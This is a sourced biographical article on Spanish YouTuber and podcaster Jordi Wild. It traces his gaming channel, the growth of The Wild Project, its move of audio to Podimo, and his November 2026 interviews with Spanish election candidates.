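# Jordi Wild: from a YouTube gaming channel to The Wild Project

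## El Rincón de Giorgio and the years before the podcast, 2013 to 2019

Jordi Wild, whose real name is Jordi Carrillo de Albornoz Torres, is a Spanish YouTuber and podcaster born in Manresa, Catalonia, in 1984. He hosts The Wild Project, a long-form talk podcast that he started in 2020 and publishes as video and audio. Its YouTube channel had about 7.5 million subscribers in November 2026, when he published interviews with three of the candidates in Spain's general election, including the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. The Sánchez interview passed 4.8 million views in under a day, according to *De hacer el cabra en YouTube a entrevistar al presidente del Gobierno*, a profile on the technology site Xataka (de Luis, 2026). *El 'efecto Wild Project'* (Mercadal Serrano, 2026) described him as YouTube's former "canallita" (little rascal), who now wanted to be the electoral guide of a generation.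 He earned the "canallita" label on an earlier channel, El Rincón de Giorgio ("Giorgio's Corner").

### A gaming channel and what grew out of it

Wild opened El Rincón de Giorgio on 22 March 2013, when he was 28. He had studied psychology at the University of Barcelona, though he does not practise. He said in an interview with Marketing4eCommerce, *Jordi Wild (El Rincón de Giorgio)* (2017), that he started uploading videos for fun and never imagined making a profession of it.

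The channel's first months are not entirely clear. *Jordi Wild*, an undated celebrity database entry and not a strong source, describes Wild's first video as a commentary on the console generation that included the PlayStation 3, Xbox 360 and Wii. The oldest video on the channel dates from August 2013, five months after the channel opened. Wild either removed earlier videos or posted nothing until that summer.

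In those days he mainly made gameplay videos, a genre that Elorriaga Illera and Monge Benito (2018), in *La profesionalización de los youtubers*, define as the YouTuber's talk laid over a screen recording of the game. The talk matters more than the player's skill. When two people play the same level, viewers choose whoever is funnier or better company. His choice of genre was not original. Padro Solanet Casajuana, in an undergraduate thesis of 2020, dates the lasting popularity of gameplays on YouTube from around 2010 and counts seven gaming channels among the ten most followed in Spain.

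Besides gaming videos, Wild published parodies and reaction videos, in which he filmed himself responding to something he was watching. Much of his comedy was black humour. He also took on challenges, stunts that YouTubers copied from one another. Thirteen years later, when he was about to interview the election candidates, the headline of El Español's *Jordi Wild, del 'reto de la sandía'* (2026) still identified him by one of them, the "watermelon challenge".

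Wild's father played the recurring character Papa Giorgio and later came on the podcast as a guest. In January 2020 Wild made a video of fifty facts about Papa Giorgio, and its title was a question about what his father was like outside the role.

Comedy on YouTube had its own conventions by then, which Pibernat-Vila (2021) lists in *Misoginia youtuber; conseguir audiencia con humor sexista*: the creator films at home with a small camera, keeps the video to ten or fifteen minutes, publishes on a regular day, cuts fast, adds zooms and distorted sound, and talks in an exaggerated way, often shouting. By his later account, Wild's own videos ran to about twenty minutes, which is longer than this norm but much shorter than a podcast episode.

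He also appeared with other YouTubers, including Luzu, Zorman and AuronPlay. A joint video introduces each creator to the other's followers, and AuronPlay had 6.2 million in October 2017. From that autumn, Wild and AuronPlay shared a management company, Divimove, which also represented the prankster and comedian Wismichu.

### Subscribers and views

Every YouTube channel has a subscriber count and a view count, but neither measures how many people watch it. A subscriber is an account that follows the channel for free, and its owner may watch every video or may have forgotten the channel years ago. Views are the total number of times people have played the videos, so one fan who watches a video five times can add five. The total keeps rising long after a video is published. Elorriaga Illera and Monge Benito describe YouTube as "file television", an archive from which viewers pick what they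 want, rather than a broadcast schedule.

The best dated figures for El Rincón de Giorgio come from a table of Spain's leading YouTubers that uses Social Blade statistics from 6 October 2017. The channel had 6,931,452 subscribers and 1,196 million views, an average of about 22 million views a month since it opened. It ranked seventh in the country by subscribers, and El Rubius ranked first with 25.9 million. Wild's rank could be off by a place or so, because the two channels just above his have subscriber counts that match down to the last digit, which must be a copying error.

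The press credited him with 7 million subscribers that same autumn, which is a fair rounding. Marketing4eCommerce ranked him among the top three YouTubers in Spain, with more than 30 million views a month. The monthly figure is plausible for a channel that was still growing. The ranking is harder to accept, because Wild was seventh in the table by both total views and subscribers, and the magazine was covering his signing with Divimove.

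The later figures are undated. The celebrity-database entry lists "more than 12 million" subscribers, and a fuller count lists 12.3 million subscribers and 1.8 billion views. By the fuller count, subscribers had grown by more than three quarters since October 2017, but views had grown by only half. At the pace the magazine reported in 2017, the channel would have gained those roughly 600 million extra views in twenty months. If the fuller count is at all recent, people kept subscribing to El Rincón de Giorgio but watched its videos much less than before, unless Wild deleted enough old videos to lower the total. The subscriber count is therefore a poor guide to how many people watch the channel now.

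### What the channel paid and what it demanded

In 2017 Spanish YouTubers lived on advertising. Elorriaga Illera and Monge Benito explain that YouTube did not then offer the monthly subscriptions or small payments per video that other platforms had, so creators had two sources of income. Companies could buy advertisements from Google, YouTube's owner, which placed them on videos and shared the proceeds with the creator. Or a company could make a private deal with a YouTuber to have its product appear in a video. El Rubius, for instance, made videos for Domino's Pizza and Kit Kat in his usual joking tone. Elorriaga Illera and Monge Benito thought that all ten channels in their table, including Wild's, probably earned enough from the advertisements Google placed to support a full-time creator without private deals.

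The second source suited some creators better than others. Their study focuses on Verdeliss, a mother of six who filmed her family's daily life and had 1.1 million subscribers, less than a sixth of Wild's total. They argue that many brands found her more attractive because her viewers were largely women with children and money to spend, while the big gaming channels drew younger viewers, many of them minors. Early research that they cite also suggests that audiences may trust a YouTuber less after a sponsorship, especially when the brand doesn't suit the YouTuber's personality. Wild had reason to take this risk seriously because he was known for black humour.

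Asked what YouTube offered brands, Wild said that it opened the doors of millions of homes and that this brought responsibility. He thought companies would do well on the platform if they adapted to its formats and knew what its audience was likely to reject. In October 2017 he signed with Divimove, which was to advise him, manage his artistic work and find him commercial partners through its agency, Brandboost. By then he also had a clothing label, Wild Style, launched that year, and two books, the comic *Sueños de acero y neón* ("Dreams of Steel and Neon") and *Jorgemyte, agente de la PEM*.

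Wild told Marketing4eCommerce that a video could easily take seven or eight hours from idea to publication, and that he published at least three a week, which adds up to at least 21 to 24 hours of work. He thought up the concept, wrote a script, recorded it, re-recorded whatever had gone badly and then edited, which usually took longest. Some formats took him days or whole weeks. He also had to answer followers, read proposals and run his clothing label. He advised beginners to be themselves and, above all, to be consistent.

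### The break of 2017

On 18 September 2017, six weeks before that interview appeared, La Vanguardia reported Wild's announcement that he was "quemado" (burned out) and would take a rest and make fewer videos. Later accounts go further, and De Luis writes that he withdrew from YouTube for a time. Any absence must have been short, because he signed with Divimove in October and in early November spoke in the present tense of making three videos a week. He may have meant his usual pace rather than that month's output, but he spoke as though he was still active on YouTube.

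He returned with a gangsta rap video, "YouTube: Estado Crítico" ("YouTube: Critical State"), which he made with the rapper Dante. That autumn he told Marketing4eCommerce that creators could not go on offering what they had offered four years earlier, because the public would eventually get fed up and say "enough". He was complaining about repetition as much as about hours. The repetition may better explain what he did next, since he could have dealt with tiredness by making fewer videos of the same kind.

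Other YouTubers were soon saying similar things in public. El Rubius, the most followed YouTuber in Spain, told his viewers in May 2018 that he was struggling with anxiety and would take time off. Only weeks earlier, he had hosted a Fortnite broadcast with more than 1.1 million viewers, and he had just announced an animated series, according to Tubefilter's *Spanish YouTube Star El Rubius Says He Has “Hit A Wall”* (2018). Michigan Public's *The Relentless Pace Of Satisfying Fans Is Burning Out Some YouTube Stars* (2018) includes the case of Elle Mills, a YouTuber who stopped posting for a month to look after her mental health. Wild had made his announcement about eight months before El Rubius. Because such different creators had the same complaint, his fatigue looks more like a hazard of the job than a personal failing.

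### The accusations of sexism

On 12 December 2017 Magnet, a section of Xataka, published a profile that placed Wild at the centre of YouTube's latest dispute over sexism. Its headline described him as a 33-year-old YouTuber living a second adolescence amid accusations of machismo. The jibe about his age had some basis, since he was older than fellow YouTubers El Rubius, born in 1990, and Wismichu, born in 1993. Wild has since described finding success later as an advantage, telling the newspaper El Mundo in 2022 that if he had made it at twenty he would have become the biggest jerk in Spain, though he used a ruder word.

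Jokes at women's expense were common among the comedians he was competing with. Pibernat-Vila found that El Rubius, Wismichu and the Chilean Germán Garmendia all used gender stereotypes and sexist humour in their videos from their early days. In the first video on El Rubius's main channel, a gameplay from January 2012, a caption orders a female character to get scrubbing. Wismichu, playing online, insulted a woman's skill and propositioned her sexually. Pibernat-Vila concludes that such humour is very useful for winning an audience on YouTube.

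Her evidence does not fully support that conclusion. She chose three men who were already famous and had no comparison group, such as comedians who avoided such jokes or who made them and failed. She does show that the three men made these jokes from the start and still reached the top. Wild is not one of her cases, so the study describes people he associated with but neither supports nor weakens the charge against him. The subject came up again in November 2026, when he apologised for saying that 44 victims of gender violence did not amount to a generalised problem of murders (Molina, 2026, *Jordi Wild pide perdón por decir que 44 víctimas de violencia*).

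### Short films and longer formats

Alongside his weekly videos, Wild kept working on film projects that took more time. In 2016 he released *Wild*, an action short in which he also starred. He wrote the script for another action short, *Vendetta: La Película* (2018), and played a character named Tommaso Marino. The film database Peliplat also lists *The Conversation*, from the same year. In October 2019 he played a detective in a mystery short, *Ella llevaba una diadema azul* ("She Was Wearing a Blue Headband"). More recently, Cervantes (2026) reports in *Después del éxito de Backrooms y Obsession* that Wild is thinking of making his own horror film, after the success of two low-budget films in the genre.

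Wild's psychology degree is weak evidence of an early interest in the four-hour conversations he later became known for, since he did not make a career of psychology and for years afterwards published mostly comedy. His films are somewhat better evidence, because he kept spending days and weeks on them even though he had a reliable short format. A passing remark from 2017 is stronger still. When he told Marketing4eCommerce how much his formats differed, he listed interviews along with films, music videos and reaction videos. He was therefore already interviewing people on El Rincón de Giorgio more than two years before he built a show around it.

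The magazine's last question was what he imagined YouTube would be like in 2020. Wild called the question complicated. He expected new formats to emerge and hoped videos would be more professional and better made.

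## How The Wild Project began and how an episode is made

According to De Luis, Wild describes the change as a move from 20-minute videos to four-hour podcasts, and considers The Wild Project the biggest project of his life. In March 2021, Wild told the music magazine RockZone that Joe Rogan's podcasts had inspired him and that he was flattered when people called him the "Spanish Joe Rogan". Rogan is an American comedian who became one of the world's best-known podcasters through conversations that often last three hours. His guests range from scientists and athletes to people with fringe theories.

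Long conversations also addressed his 2017 complaint about repetition, since each guest brings a new subject. But he cannot have edited them as closely as he edited his comedy, even with help. TheTVDB's *The Wild Project* (2020), an entry in a user-written television database, puts the average episode at 204 minutes. He used to spend seven or eight hours on each short video. At the same rate per minute, an average podcast episode would take him more than 70 hours, and two a week would take more than 140 of the week's 168 hours.

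The show started in March 2020, but sources disagree on the day. TheTVDB gives 2 March, while Fanlore's *The Wild Project*, a page on a wiki about fan culture, gives 20 March. The earlier date is more credible. A user created the TheTVDB entry in November 2020, during the first season, and its episode count matches the show's own numbering. It lists 289 episodes across the first four seasons, and the last numbered episode before the summer break of 2024 was #289. An accurate episode count doesn't prove the start date, however. If 2 March is right, Wild launched the podcast twelve days before Spain's government declared the state of alarm that confined people to their homes, so the lockdown was not his reason for starting.

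### Tertulias and guest episodes

The show has two main kinds of episode. In a tertulia, Wild and regular companions comment on the week's news. The word is Spanish for an informal gathering to talk, and also for a panel discussion on radio or television. In a guest episode, Wild has a long conversation with one person. Fanlore calls these episodes "1 vs 1" and describes them as the more popular kind, but gives no figures. According to Fanlore, the show published one of each every week, on Tuesdays and Thursdays.

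Tertulia #152, the first after the summer holidays, came out on Tuesday 13 September 2022. The Wild Project (2022) announced many subjects, including a streamer who had sex during a live broadcast and received almost no punishment, a year-end video called the Rewind that had fallen short of its funding target, the "25-year rule" that Leonardo DiCaprio supposedly applies to his girlfriends, and a government plan to spend more than a million euros on iPhones for members of parliament. The title mentioned the streamer and the Rewind but not the iPhones. A directory entry for the episode gives the number 16,690, apparently its length in seconds, or four hours and 38 minutes.

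Anna Cramling, a chess player and streamer, was the guest on #250, published on Thursday 14 December 2023. The main questions, listed in the episode's description (The Wild Project, 2023), were whether chess players cheat a lot, what a game lasting several hours does to the body, whether a good player has to be gifted, whether some tournaments have a toxic atmosphere, and why women have separate tournaments in a mental sport. These are questions an outsider would ask an expert. The title again featured the most dramatic material, cheating and harassment. If the directory's number is in seconds here too, the conversation lasted about three and a quarter hours.

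Guest episodes tend to be shorter than tertulias. Audible lists tertulia #288 at four hours and 23 minutes, and the next episode, with the motorcycle traveller Nico Ride Me Five, at two hours and 39 minutes.

The scheme was never rigid. Two days before Cramling's episode, the streamers IlloJuan and BaityBait took the Tuesday slot to review the year in video games with Wild, as The Wild Project (2023) announced. The companions also changed over the years. Tamayo and Leo Margets sat on the panel in October 2021, and Salva and Albert did in September 2025. In June 2024 Wild spent part of #288 explaining what had been happening with the tertulias in recent months. He opened the season in September 2025 with what he called an "old school" tertulia, evidently because he thought his audience had missed them.

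He also didn't always publish twice a week. TheTVDB's totals for the first season, from March 2020 to July 2021, average about one episode a week. The next two seasons had 75 episodes each in ten or eleven months, close to two a week outside the summer break. Output then fell to 64 episodes in the fourth season and 49 in the fifth, or little more than one a week.

Wild chooses guests from very different fields. Fanlore's list includes the footballers Gerard Piqué and Andrés Iniesta, the novelist Arturo Pérez-Reverte, the streamers Ibai and El Rubius, and specialists in science and medicine. One chapter of La Placita Amarilla's *2x24 JORDI WILD*, an interview on another podcast, is about how Pequeño Nicolás, a young man notorious in Spain as an impostor, stood Wild up. The next is about a possible interview with Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador.

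### Recording and publishing

Wild makes the show in Manresa, his home town. Diario de Navarra's *Ni Madrid ni Barcelona* (2026) describes the town as his centre of operations, and Qué!'s *El refugio de Jordi Wild* (2026) calls him an exception because most creators have moved away from where they started. Guests therefore usually travel to him, including people a Madrid television studio could reach more easily.

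The descriptions are the best evidence of how much he prepares. For a tertulia, somebody has to pick a dozen or so news stories, and for a guest episode, somebody has to choose subjects worth three hours. Neither requires a script like the ones he used to write for his comedy. On La Placita Amarilla he spent more than a quarter of an hour on how to set up a podcast and almost seven minutes on the importance of the *realizador*, the person in Spanish television who switches between cameras. If Wild's realizador does this during the recording, the video is nearly finished when the conversation ends, which would explain how a small team could publish seven hours of talk in a week.

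For the first four years, Wild released each recording as video on YouTube and as audio on podcast apps such as Spotify, Apple Podcasts and the Spanish service iVoox. He sometimes made more than one release from a long recording. In July 2024, for example, he took a conversation of nearly three hours from that year's summer special and published it as a separate episode. The guest was Juan Astray, a mercenary who had fought in Iraq, Ukraine and Somalia.

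### The 25-hour episode and the awards

The length of the episodes became an attraction in itself. For the 150th episode, in June 2022, Wild broadcast live for 25 hours, including a heated debate about communism. The broadcast was a stunt, like the challenges on El Rincón de Giorgio, but it consisted of talking.

By then the show had won its first award, Talk Show of the Year at the January 2022 ESLAND awards, which the streamer TheGrefg had founded for Spanish-speaking streamers and video creators. That November, Wild told the sports newspaper Marca that it would be a scandal if the show were not even nominated the next time. It won again, and The Wild Project (2023) led the tertulia of 31 January with the news.

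The Ondas carry more weight outside it because they come from the established radio industry. De Luis links to an earlier Xataka article whose headline presents an Ondas award as a reward for the controversy around the podcast. The prize was probably one of the Premios Ondas Globales del Podcast, a separate set of awards for podcasts, since Mercadal Serrano's article includes a photograph of Wild at their fourth gala. According to Podnews' *Saldremos mejor, Malas personas, & Meterse al Rancho among the winners* (2024), the third gala was in June 2024, so the fourth would have been in 2025 if the awards are annual. The prize category is unclear.

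PRISA Audio and the radio network Cadena SER organise these awards. Podimo, the subscription app that acquired exclusive rights to the audio of Wild's show in 2024, sponsored them that year, but nothing suggests that it influenced the jury.

### The move to Podimo

On 12 September 2024 Wild posted a four-minute message called "Important changes in The Wild Project", telling audio listeners they would have to use Podimo from then on. The video version of the show stayed on YouTube, where the new season's first episode, an interview with the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado, appeared the same day.

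The old audio feed, the public list of files that podcast apps read, still exists but no longer receives full episodes. On Audible, only two items follow the message of September 2024, and both are promotions. One is a two-minute notice from September 2025 that offers 60 free days of Podimo and a chance to win a PlayStation 5 Pro. Apple Podcasts' *The Wild Project* lists 307 items and gives the show's active years as 2020 to 2024. Podstatus' *The Wild Project* (2025) lists 309, the latest from October 2025, and the difference of two matches the number of promotions.

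So the public feed does not contain every episode. Its 307 items could include all 289 numbered episodes up to the summer of 2024, and probably do. But by February 2026 TheTVDB's season totals had reached 360, so about 71 episodes were missing from the feed. Both directories still carry the line "new episodes every Tuesday and Thursday".

The change was harder on people who listen while doing something else, because free video on YouTube is a poor substitute when they can't watch a screen. In an Apple Podcasts review from December 2020, one fan reports listening all day at work, and another, in July 2023, reports listening whenever they drive for work.

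The podcaster Ajenoaltiempo objected for a different reason in *El error de Jordi Wild que deberías evitar en tu podcast*. He concedes that earning money from audio is very hard, but advises creators to keep ownership of their work and not sell a podcast to Podimo or anyone else. This advice is sensible for an audio-only show, but it applies less well to Wild, who kept his video on YouTube and whose feed still carries a copyright notice in the show's name. An exclusive licence is not necessarily a sale, and the terms of his contract are not public. He clearly gave up the freedom to let anyone hear new episodes in any podcast app.

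### Criticism of the interviews

The usual objection to this style of interviewing is that a friendly host lets contested claims pass. Over three hours, a guest can make many claims that nobody in the room can check, though the risk is small when the guest is a chess player.

It was much larger in July 2024, when Wild released "Conspiranoicos vs Ciencia" ("Conspiracy Theorists vs Science"). The physicist and science communicator Javier Santaolalla was among the participants, and the subjects included men who had turned into lions, a cube in Antarctica, contact with extraterrestrials and the flat Earth. Audible's description presents the episode as a chance for both sides to give their arguments. That is also its best defence, because viewers who already believed the conspiracy theorists would hear a physicist answer them, which an unopposed interview would not have offered. But the debate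 lasted two hours and 19 minutes. Even with only those four subjects, that left about 35 minutes for each, shared between the two sides, and a strange claim takes far less time to make than to refute. The format also gave both sides equal standing from the start.

Three days later Wild published a follow-up conversation with Santaolalla, who described weeks of pressure over his decision to take part. Santaolalla criticised what he saw as scientific dogma and warned against permitting only one way of thinking among scientists. It's a fair subject, but nobody in the conversation represented the people who thought the debate was a mistake. The question of whether it had been right to hold the debate took up another quarter of an hour on La Placita Amarilla.

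Wild makes a general case for open conversation by advertising the show as a place for speaking "loud and clear" about the world, and some listeners value it for that. One reviewer on Apple Podcasts wrote in December 2021 that the most spectacular thing about Wild was that he let his guests express themselves freely. Another had complained six months earlier that he interrupted a lot and did not let people speak when they disagreed with him. Two reviews prove little, but the second suggests that Wild may be easy on guests he agrees with and hard on the rest, which differs from the usual criticism.

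He has often used the show to answer criticism of his own remarks. The title of an October 2021 tertulia began with the words "Jordi Wild Racista". According to The Wild Project (2021), he spoke at length in that episode about his earlier statements on Barcelona and on *menas*, the Spanish abbreviation for unaccompanied foreign minors, and rebutted those who called him racist. The episode's description named two regulars, Tamayo and Margets, as his companions, and none of his accusers. In his November 2026 apology over the 44 victims of gender violence, by contrast, he conceded the point.

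## Audience, income and political reach

The Wild Project has fewer subscribers than El Rincón de Giorgio but far more views. Its YouTube channel had 7.53 million subscribers on 1 December 2026, according to *The Wild Project* (2026), a page from CreatorDB, a company that sells data on online creators. The older channel has 12.3 million. By about the start of November 2026, the podcast channel had 4.9 billion views, or about 660 per subscriber, and El Rincón de Giorgio had 1.8 billion, or about 150 per subscriber.

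Most of those 4.9 billion views may be of extracts rather than full episodes. CreatorDB counts more than 18 uploads a week, but Wild has lately released only one or two numbered episodes a week, so the rest must be mainly extracts. Each play of a short clip adds as much to the total as a play of a four-hour tertulia.

The channel gained about 133,000 subscribers in the 30 days to 1 December, compared with 94,000 in the previous 60 days. Its daily growth therefore nearly tripled in the month of the election interviews.

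### Who listens

The audio audience is harder to track. In 2021 the show usually ranked fourth among the podcasts Spaniards played most on Spotify, and the Manresa newspaper Regió7 reported on 28 December that it had reached first place. Chart positions don't measure audience size, though, and the show's full episodes left Spotify for Podimo in September 2024. De Luis puts its following on Podimo at more than 136,000, less than 2% of the YouTube figure.

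Wild also has 3.6 million followers on Instagram and 2.4 million on TikTok. CreatorDB adds these to his YouTube subscribers for a total of 13.6 million, but that figure triple-counts anyone who follows him on all three platforms.

Information about listeners' age and country is poor. CreatorDB sells the detailed breakdown. The free text on its page describes an overwhelmingly male audience in Spain, Latin America and Spanish-speaking communities elsewhere, but the company wrote it with the help of AI and wants to sell advertising campaigns. A Latin American following is plausible for a large show in Spanish. Mercadal Serrano's mention of a "generation" is only a columnist's impression of the audience's age.

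It is safer to call The Wild Project one of the most followed podcasts in Spanish than to call Wild the most followed YouTuber in Spanish, or even in Spain. His two main channels have 19.8 million subscribers between them, counting twice anyone who follows both. El Rubius alone already had more than that in 2017.

### Revenue

Wild's company had revenue of about 2.4 million euros in 2024, according to Pastor (2026), in *Cuánto gana Jordi Wild con sus entrevistas*. De Luis gives a figure of more than two million. These amounts are before staff, studio, equipment and other costs, so neither figure is a measure of how much Wild himself earned.

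Pastor mentions advertising income as well as the company's revenue. Adding the two could count the same money twice, because a YouTuber's advertising income often goes through his company and may already be part of the 2.4 million.

Wild also earns income from sponsors. CreatorDB names NordVPN, Saily, Trade Republic, Lenovo's gaming brand Legion and Podimo, and lists five sponsored YouTube videos between January and May 2026. It also estimates that a sponsored Instagram post by Wild would cost between 44,000 and 102,000 dollars, based on rates for creators of similar size rather than on his contracts. The 2024 accounts cover less than four months of the exclusive agreement with Podimo.

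Wild also organises a fighting event, the Dogfight Wild Tournament, and published a gothic horror novel, *La abadía sin ojos* ("The Abbey Without Eyes"), on 5 November 2026. It is unclear whether the income from these goes through the same company.

### Machado and Maduro

In September 2024, President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela attacked the show over Wild's interview with María Corina Machado. Venezuela was in a political crisis after July's disputed presidential election. The episode's title mentioned murder, torture and the claim that Maduro wanted to silence Machado.

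Maduro answered almost at once. He criticised Machado and ridiculed Wild for supposedly thinking that an influencer in Spain could be decisive in Venezuela. He called Wild "Will", told him several times that he would "dry up", and described him as someone who worked with animals. Spanish newspapers concluded that Maduro had confused The Wild Project with *Wild Frank*, a wildlife programme presented by Frank Cuesta.

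Wild treated the threat as a joke. He posted the video on X and asked his followers to design a poster for a fight between himself, Maduro and Elon Musk. In January 2026, after the United States captured Maduro, Wild asked him on X who was dried up now.

Maduro's reply gave the interview valuable publicity. It is weaker evidence of Wild's influence in Venezuela, since Maduro evidently knew so little about the show that he attacked another presenter's work by mistake.

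### The terms of the election interviews

Wild had already tried to interview Spain's main candidates before the 2023 general election, but the interviews never happened. Sánchez instead appeared on another podcast, La Pija y la Quinqui, which helped him seem approachable, as Tones (2026) recalls in *Jordi Wild culmina su transformación en "el Joe Rogan español"*.

In a video in October 2026, Wild invited Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister; Alberto Núñez Feijóo, leader of the conservative People's Party; and Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right party Vox. Feijóo accepted within hours in a TikTok video, joking that an interview was easier than getting into a ring with Wild. Abascal replied "cuenta conmigo" (count me in). Wild said that, the day before he announced the idea, someone "very close" to Sánchez had written to him about a conversation.

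Tones sets out Wild's conditions:

- Each party had to send its leader, not a spokesperson.
- Wild would not hand over questions in advance.
- The conversations would last 50 to 90 minutes. Wild would not edit them, and the candidates could not ask him to cut anything.
- If one of the three refused, he would interview none of them.

Because cuts were banned, candidates did not have to fear that Wild would rearrange their answers, and viewers knew that no adviser had removed a blunder. The all-or-none rule put pressure on anyone who hesitated, because one refusal would spoil the chance for the others. But it also gave each guest a veto over the rest, a weakness Tones saw before anybody had withdrawn.

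Wild was also waiting for the parties to the left of the Socialists, and Ada Colau, a former mayor of Barcelona, eventually took the fourth interview slot. All four candidates had agreed by 26 October, according to Qué!'s *Jordi Wild entrevista a cuatro candidatos políticos* (2026). Wild would publish all the interviews on 13 November and have two journalists in the studio to check facts. They were Javier Collado and Iván Muñoz (Castellanos, *Javier Collado e Iván Muñoz son los periodistas que verifican las entrevistas*, 2026). This was a sensible addition, since critics had complained that guests' claims went unchallenged on his show.

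Wild did not expect everyone to consider him neutral. Qué! quoted him in the headline of *Jordi Wild salta del 'reto de la sandía' a entrevistar a Sánchez* (2026) as saying "Para la izquierda soy un facha" (to the left I'm a fascist).

### Abascal withdraws

Two days before publication, the news broke that Abascal had cancelled. Martínez Olmos (2026), in *Vox en estado de shock*, described a revolt among Vox's own sympathisers. The economist Juan Ramón Rallo and the commentators Jano García and InfoVlogger were among the right-wing figures who questioned the decision, which they thought was a campaign error. The headline quoted a complaint that Vox had thrown away everything it had gained with David Broncano, who hosts La Revuelta, the comedy talk show on Spanish public television where Abascal had recently appeared.

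Abascal did not change his mind, and his response, "Lo siento por él" (I'm sorry for him), made another ESdiario headline. Wild said he noticed a lot of fear among politicians, "not towards me, but in general". The remark accompanied El Español's *Vea las entrevistas completas de Jordi Wild a Sánchez, Feijóo y Colau* (2026). Feijóo said that everyone had known the format and that he kept his word, though each candidate had his own strategy.

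The episode was embarrassing for Abascal because he had publicly accepted the invitation a month earlier. Some outlets later wrote that he had refused it, which obscures his earlier acceptance.

The cancellation also made Wild better known. In *Jordi Wild, ¿quién es Jordi Wild?*, Martín Beaumont (2026) supposed that many people were hearing his name for the first time, even though his channel had over seven million subscribers. Wild's post about the cancellation had reached 36 million views on X by 12 November. According to ADSLZone's *Cuánto ha ganado Jordi Wild con el tuit* (2026), the post would have earned him hundreds of dollars rather than thousands, because X pays only for views by its Premium users.

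Under the original rule, Wild should now have dropped the other three interviews. It is not clear how he justified going ahead. He probably did so because the rule had already helped persuade the candidates to take part, and enforcing it would have let Abascal cancel his rivals' interviews along with his own. Wild had also announced a date, and Sánchez, Feijóo and Colau had kept their side of the agreement.

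### Views and television audiences

The three interviews came out on 13 November and had about six million views between them by 18:30. elDiario.es' *Las tres entrevistas de Jordi Wild a Colau, Feijóo y Sánchez* (2026) called this their first ten hours, but Sánchez's interview, the last of the three, had not been out that long. It must have appeared around noon, since El Español was offering all three by 12:15 and de Luis wrote at 11:40 the next day that it was less than 24 hours old.

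That evening, Qué!'s *Jordi Wild rompe con sus entrevistas del 29N* (2026) reported a lower total, 3.1 million views "in hours", but did not say when the views were counted. The figure probably dates from earlier in the day.

De Luis counted 4.8 million views for Sánchez, about four million for Feijóo and about three million for Colau by 11:40 on 14 November. The total had nearly doubled overnight. A slightly earlier count by Sandra Sánchez (2026), in *Sánchez da la vuelta al marcador frente a Feijóo*, gave the prime minister 4.6 million and Feijóo 4.2 million. She presented the prime minister's lead as a comeback because Feijóo had led at first, but Feijóo's interview also came out first, so his early lead is weak evidence of which candidate viewers preferred.

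The press soon compared these numbers with television audiences. Sánchez's appearance on La Revuelta on 22 October averaged 4.38 million viewers, and Qué!'s *La entrevista de Jordi Wild a Pedro Sánchez revienta YouTube* (2026) reported that Wild's 4.8 million had beaten it. De Luis made the same comparison but pointed out that the two figures measure different things.

The measuring company calculates a programme's average audience by averaging the number of people watching at each minute, so somebody who watches half the programme counts as half a viewer. YouTube counts one full view when somebody watches ten minutes of a two-hour interview.

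The number of people who see some part of a programme can be much larger than its average audience. When Sánchez gave an interview to the evening news on TVE, the public broadcaster, the average audience was 2.027 million, but 3.965 million people saw some part of it, according to El Cronista's *Pedro Sánchez rompe el silencio*. The second number is almost twice the first and is more comparable to a view count. If the same ratio held for La Revuelta, about 8.6 million people saw some of Sánchez's appearance there. That would reverse the result, though the estimate is rough because people watch a comedy show and a news interview differently.

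Views can also be converted into an average audience by multiplying them by the average time watched and dividing by the length of the video. Sánchez's interview lasted almost two hours. If the average view lasted 30 minutes, its 4.8 million views would equal an average audience of about 1.2 million. An average of one hour would give 2.4 million. To match La Revuelta's 4.38 million, the average view would have to last about 110 minutes, which would require nearly everyone who started the interview to finish it. The actual average is in the channel's statistics, which Wild can see but are not public.

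YouTube's view count understates the audience in some ways. Views kept rising after that Saturday morning, and a couple watching together add only one view, whereas television audience figures count people. But YouTube's total includes viewers abroad, who matter less to a Spanish candidate because most of them cannot vote in Spain. The figures show that the interviews drew an unusually large audience for political conversations of this length, but not that more people watched Sánchez with Wild than with Broncano.

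### How the press judged the interviews

Jordi Wild's interviews focused mainly on trains, housing, corruption and Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, according to *Trens, habitatge, corrupció i Ceuta centren les entrevistes de Jordi Wild* (Chimeno Subirats, 2026).

Critics on the left and the right agreed that Wild had been fairly gentle. Sáenz de Ugarte (2026) wrote in *Sánchez, Feijóo y Colau se internan en el mundo no muy peligroso*, published in the left-leaning elDiario.es, that nobody got hurt. He thought the candidates were delighted to do the interviews if it meant reaching voters with little interest in politics. On the right, Pablo Molina (2026) concluded in *A Jordi Wild se le olvidó preguntar por la corrupción* that YouTubers were bad at frightening politicians.

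The right-wing critics complained mainly about the Sánchez interview. Molina's headline accused Wild of forgetting to ask about corruption, which is hard to reconcile with Chimeno Subirats's list. Ibáñez (2026), in *Jordi Wild perdona a Sánchez las preguntas más comprometidas*, made a narrower and stronger case. Wild had promised a demanding interview with no forbidden subjects, yet Sánchez spent almost two hours with him without answering for the court cases of his wife, Begoña Gómez, his brother, David Sánchez, or the former attorney general Álvaro García Ortiz. Ibáñez's headline added that the omission raised suspicions. The omission is serious in an interview of that length, but it does not prove that Wild and Sánchez had a secret agreement, and Wild may just have chosen his questions badly.

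The El Español column *¿Por qué Jordi Wild no le ha preguntado a Sánchez por las saunas?* (2026) accused Wild of treating the two main candidates unequally by raising Marcial Dorado, a convicted smuggler whom Feijóo knew in the 1990s, but not the saunas that Sánchez's opponents connect with his wife's family. It concluded that Wild was no alternative to journalism. The column went online at 14:15, only about two hours after the Sánchez interview, but its comparison is fair. If Wild asks one candidate about an old personal connection, viewers can expect him to ask the other about his.

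The fact-checkers disappointed at least one viewer. After watching the interviews with Feijóo and Colau, the blogger Ugo Sin Hache (2026) wrote in *Querido Jordi Wild* that Wild had used the two journalists only once, and that the result was confusing because they traced the data to the newspaper El Mundo but did not know where El Mundo had got it. This is thin evidence, since the blogger is not a journalist and had not written about the Sánchez interview. But it points to a real difficulty with checking facts during a conversation, because two people in a studio can find out who published a number much faster than they can find out whether it is right.

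Ondarra (2026), in *Jordi Wild y el efecto Joe Rogan*, doubted that such interviews substantially change how people vote, but thought voters should consider a candidate's cowardice in avoiding them. He recalled that Kamala Harris had regretted not going on Rogan's podcast before she lost the 2024 American presidential election. Wild's view counts cannot show whether his interviews change votes, because they do not separate undecided Spanish voters from committed supporters or people in other countries.

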